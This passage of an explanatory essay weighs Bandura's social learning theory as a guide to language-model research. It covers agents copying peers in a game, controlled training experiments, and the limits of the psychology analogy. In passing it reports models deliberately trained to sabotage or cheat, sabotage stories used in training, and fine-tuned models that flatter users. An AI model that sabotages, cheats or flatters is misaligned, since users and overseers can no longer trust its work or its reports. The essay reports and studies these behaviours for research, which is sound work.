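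In 93.2% of comparable cases, the machine a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best one it had found itself. But once the agents could see a good machine, they converged on it and stopped looking for better ones. Some also spent so long deliberating that they had no tokens left to play. Qwen agents completed a play in 81% of rounds when they could observe peers and in 98% when they could not. Jha and colleagues then reserved tokens for playing and, in a separate test, forced some independent exploration. Each change fixed the problem it targeted, but neither gave the agents that could observe peers a reliable advantage.

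In a harder version, groups of five agents wrote and revised instructions for themselves and could copy one another's. One model found useful instructions sooner and another used a third fewer tokens, but again neither clearly outperformed solo learners on the same budget. The timing of observation may matter. When each agent had four observations, GLM-5.3-Flash groups finished 2.4 percentage points higher if the observations were spread across the run than if all four came early, presumably because peers had produced something worth copying by the time of the later observations.

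These agents' parameters never changed, so the experiment is about decisions to copy and tells us little about what a model learns from training text. It also covers only a few models and tasks. Still, it is a reason not to assume that agents will use good examples well just because they can see them.

### Experiments nobody could run on children

A child can see a film for the first time only once, so Bandura had to compare different children and rely on random assignment to make the groups similar. Researchers who study models can start two copies from identical parameters and train them on texts that differ by a single word. They know everything each copy has read in the experiment, and neither copy is exposed to outside influences such as family. They can also deliberately train a model to sabotage or cheat.

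Researchers can also take many more measurements of a model than of a person. *Story Imprinting* used 720 conversations with a rude user and 720 with a polite one for each model trained on the sabotage stories. Zhao and colleagues replaced a trained model's activations at one layer with those from before its training. Psychologists can't temporarily restore a child's brain to its state before a film in this way. In Zhao's experiment, behaviours that had spread widely depended more on the part of the input that marks the start of any assistant reply, while those that had stayed narrow depended more on the system prompt.

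This control has limits. Training involves some chance, so researchers need to run each experiment several times, which Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to do. It is also hard to change only one thing about a text, as with the stories about helpful and dismissive characters.

A precise result about one model may not hold for the next. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models showed a trait, such as flattering users, in subjects the training had not covered. But the rates in different subjects were often related in a regular way across several families of models. If this pattern holds more widely, researchers could predict some of a new model's behaviour from tests on older ones.

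### Does the analogy add anything?

A sceptic could argue that experiments this good make Bandura's theory unnecessary, because developers can train a model on the text they are worried about and measure what happens. The analogy would then add only familiar words that make models seem more human than they are.

The comparison has still been useful so far. Jha and colleagues took their game from tournaments that researchers had used to study social learning. They also found, as the anthropologist Alan Rogers had described in 1988, that copying helps the individual who copies but leaves fewer individuals making discoveries. From the scores alone, someone might have concluded that the agents were copying the wrong peers. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages to explain them, an idea they took from how adults bring up children, and this worked better than deleting the pages. *Whether, Not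 Which* used passages written with clinical expertise that conveyed emotion without emotional keywords. Using these passages showed that models detect emotion separately from identifying which emotion it is, which standard methods had missed.

The analogy is less useful in other cases. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to a school play, since a child praised for bullying learns to bully, but one praised for playing a bully learns to act. This comparison is memorable, but it explains a result that researchers already had. It can also mislead, since Tan and colleagues improved their models' behaviour by calling them evil, which few parents would try with a child. Sheltering a model first and explaining harm later had mixed results. Sutherland's theory predicted the behaviour of DeepSeek's agents much better than that of the other models in the team chats.

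These examples can't show how often such analogies succeed, because researchers seldom publish the ones that led nowhere. Psychology also isn't the only source of predictions, since a language model made better predictions than machine-learning researchers in Ye and colleagues' test. But that test supplied the dataset and the possible answers, so someone still has to think of the experiment.

Only experiments on models can show how models behave, but psychology can help developers choose which experiments to run. It is most useful where its predictions differ from those of the simplest account of training. For example, the two differ on whether punishing a character at the end of a story makes imitation less likely, and a developer who thought of training only as learning to predict text might never test different endings.
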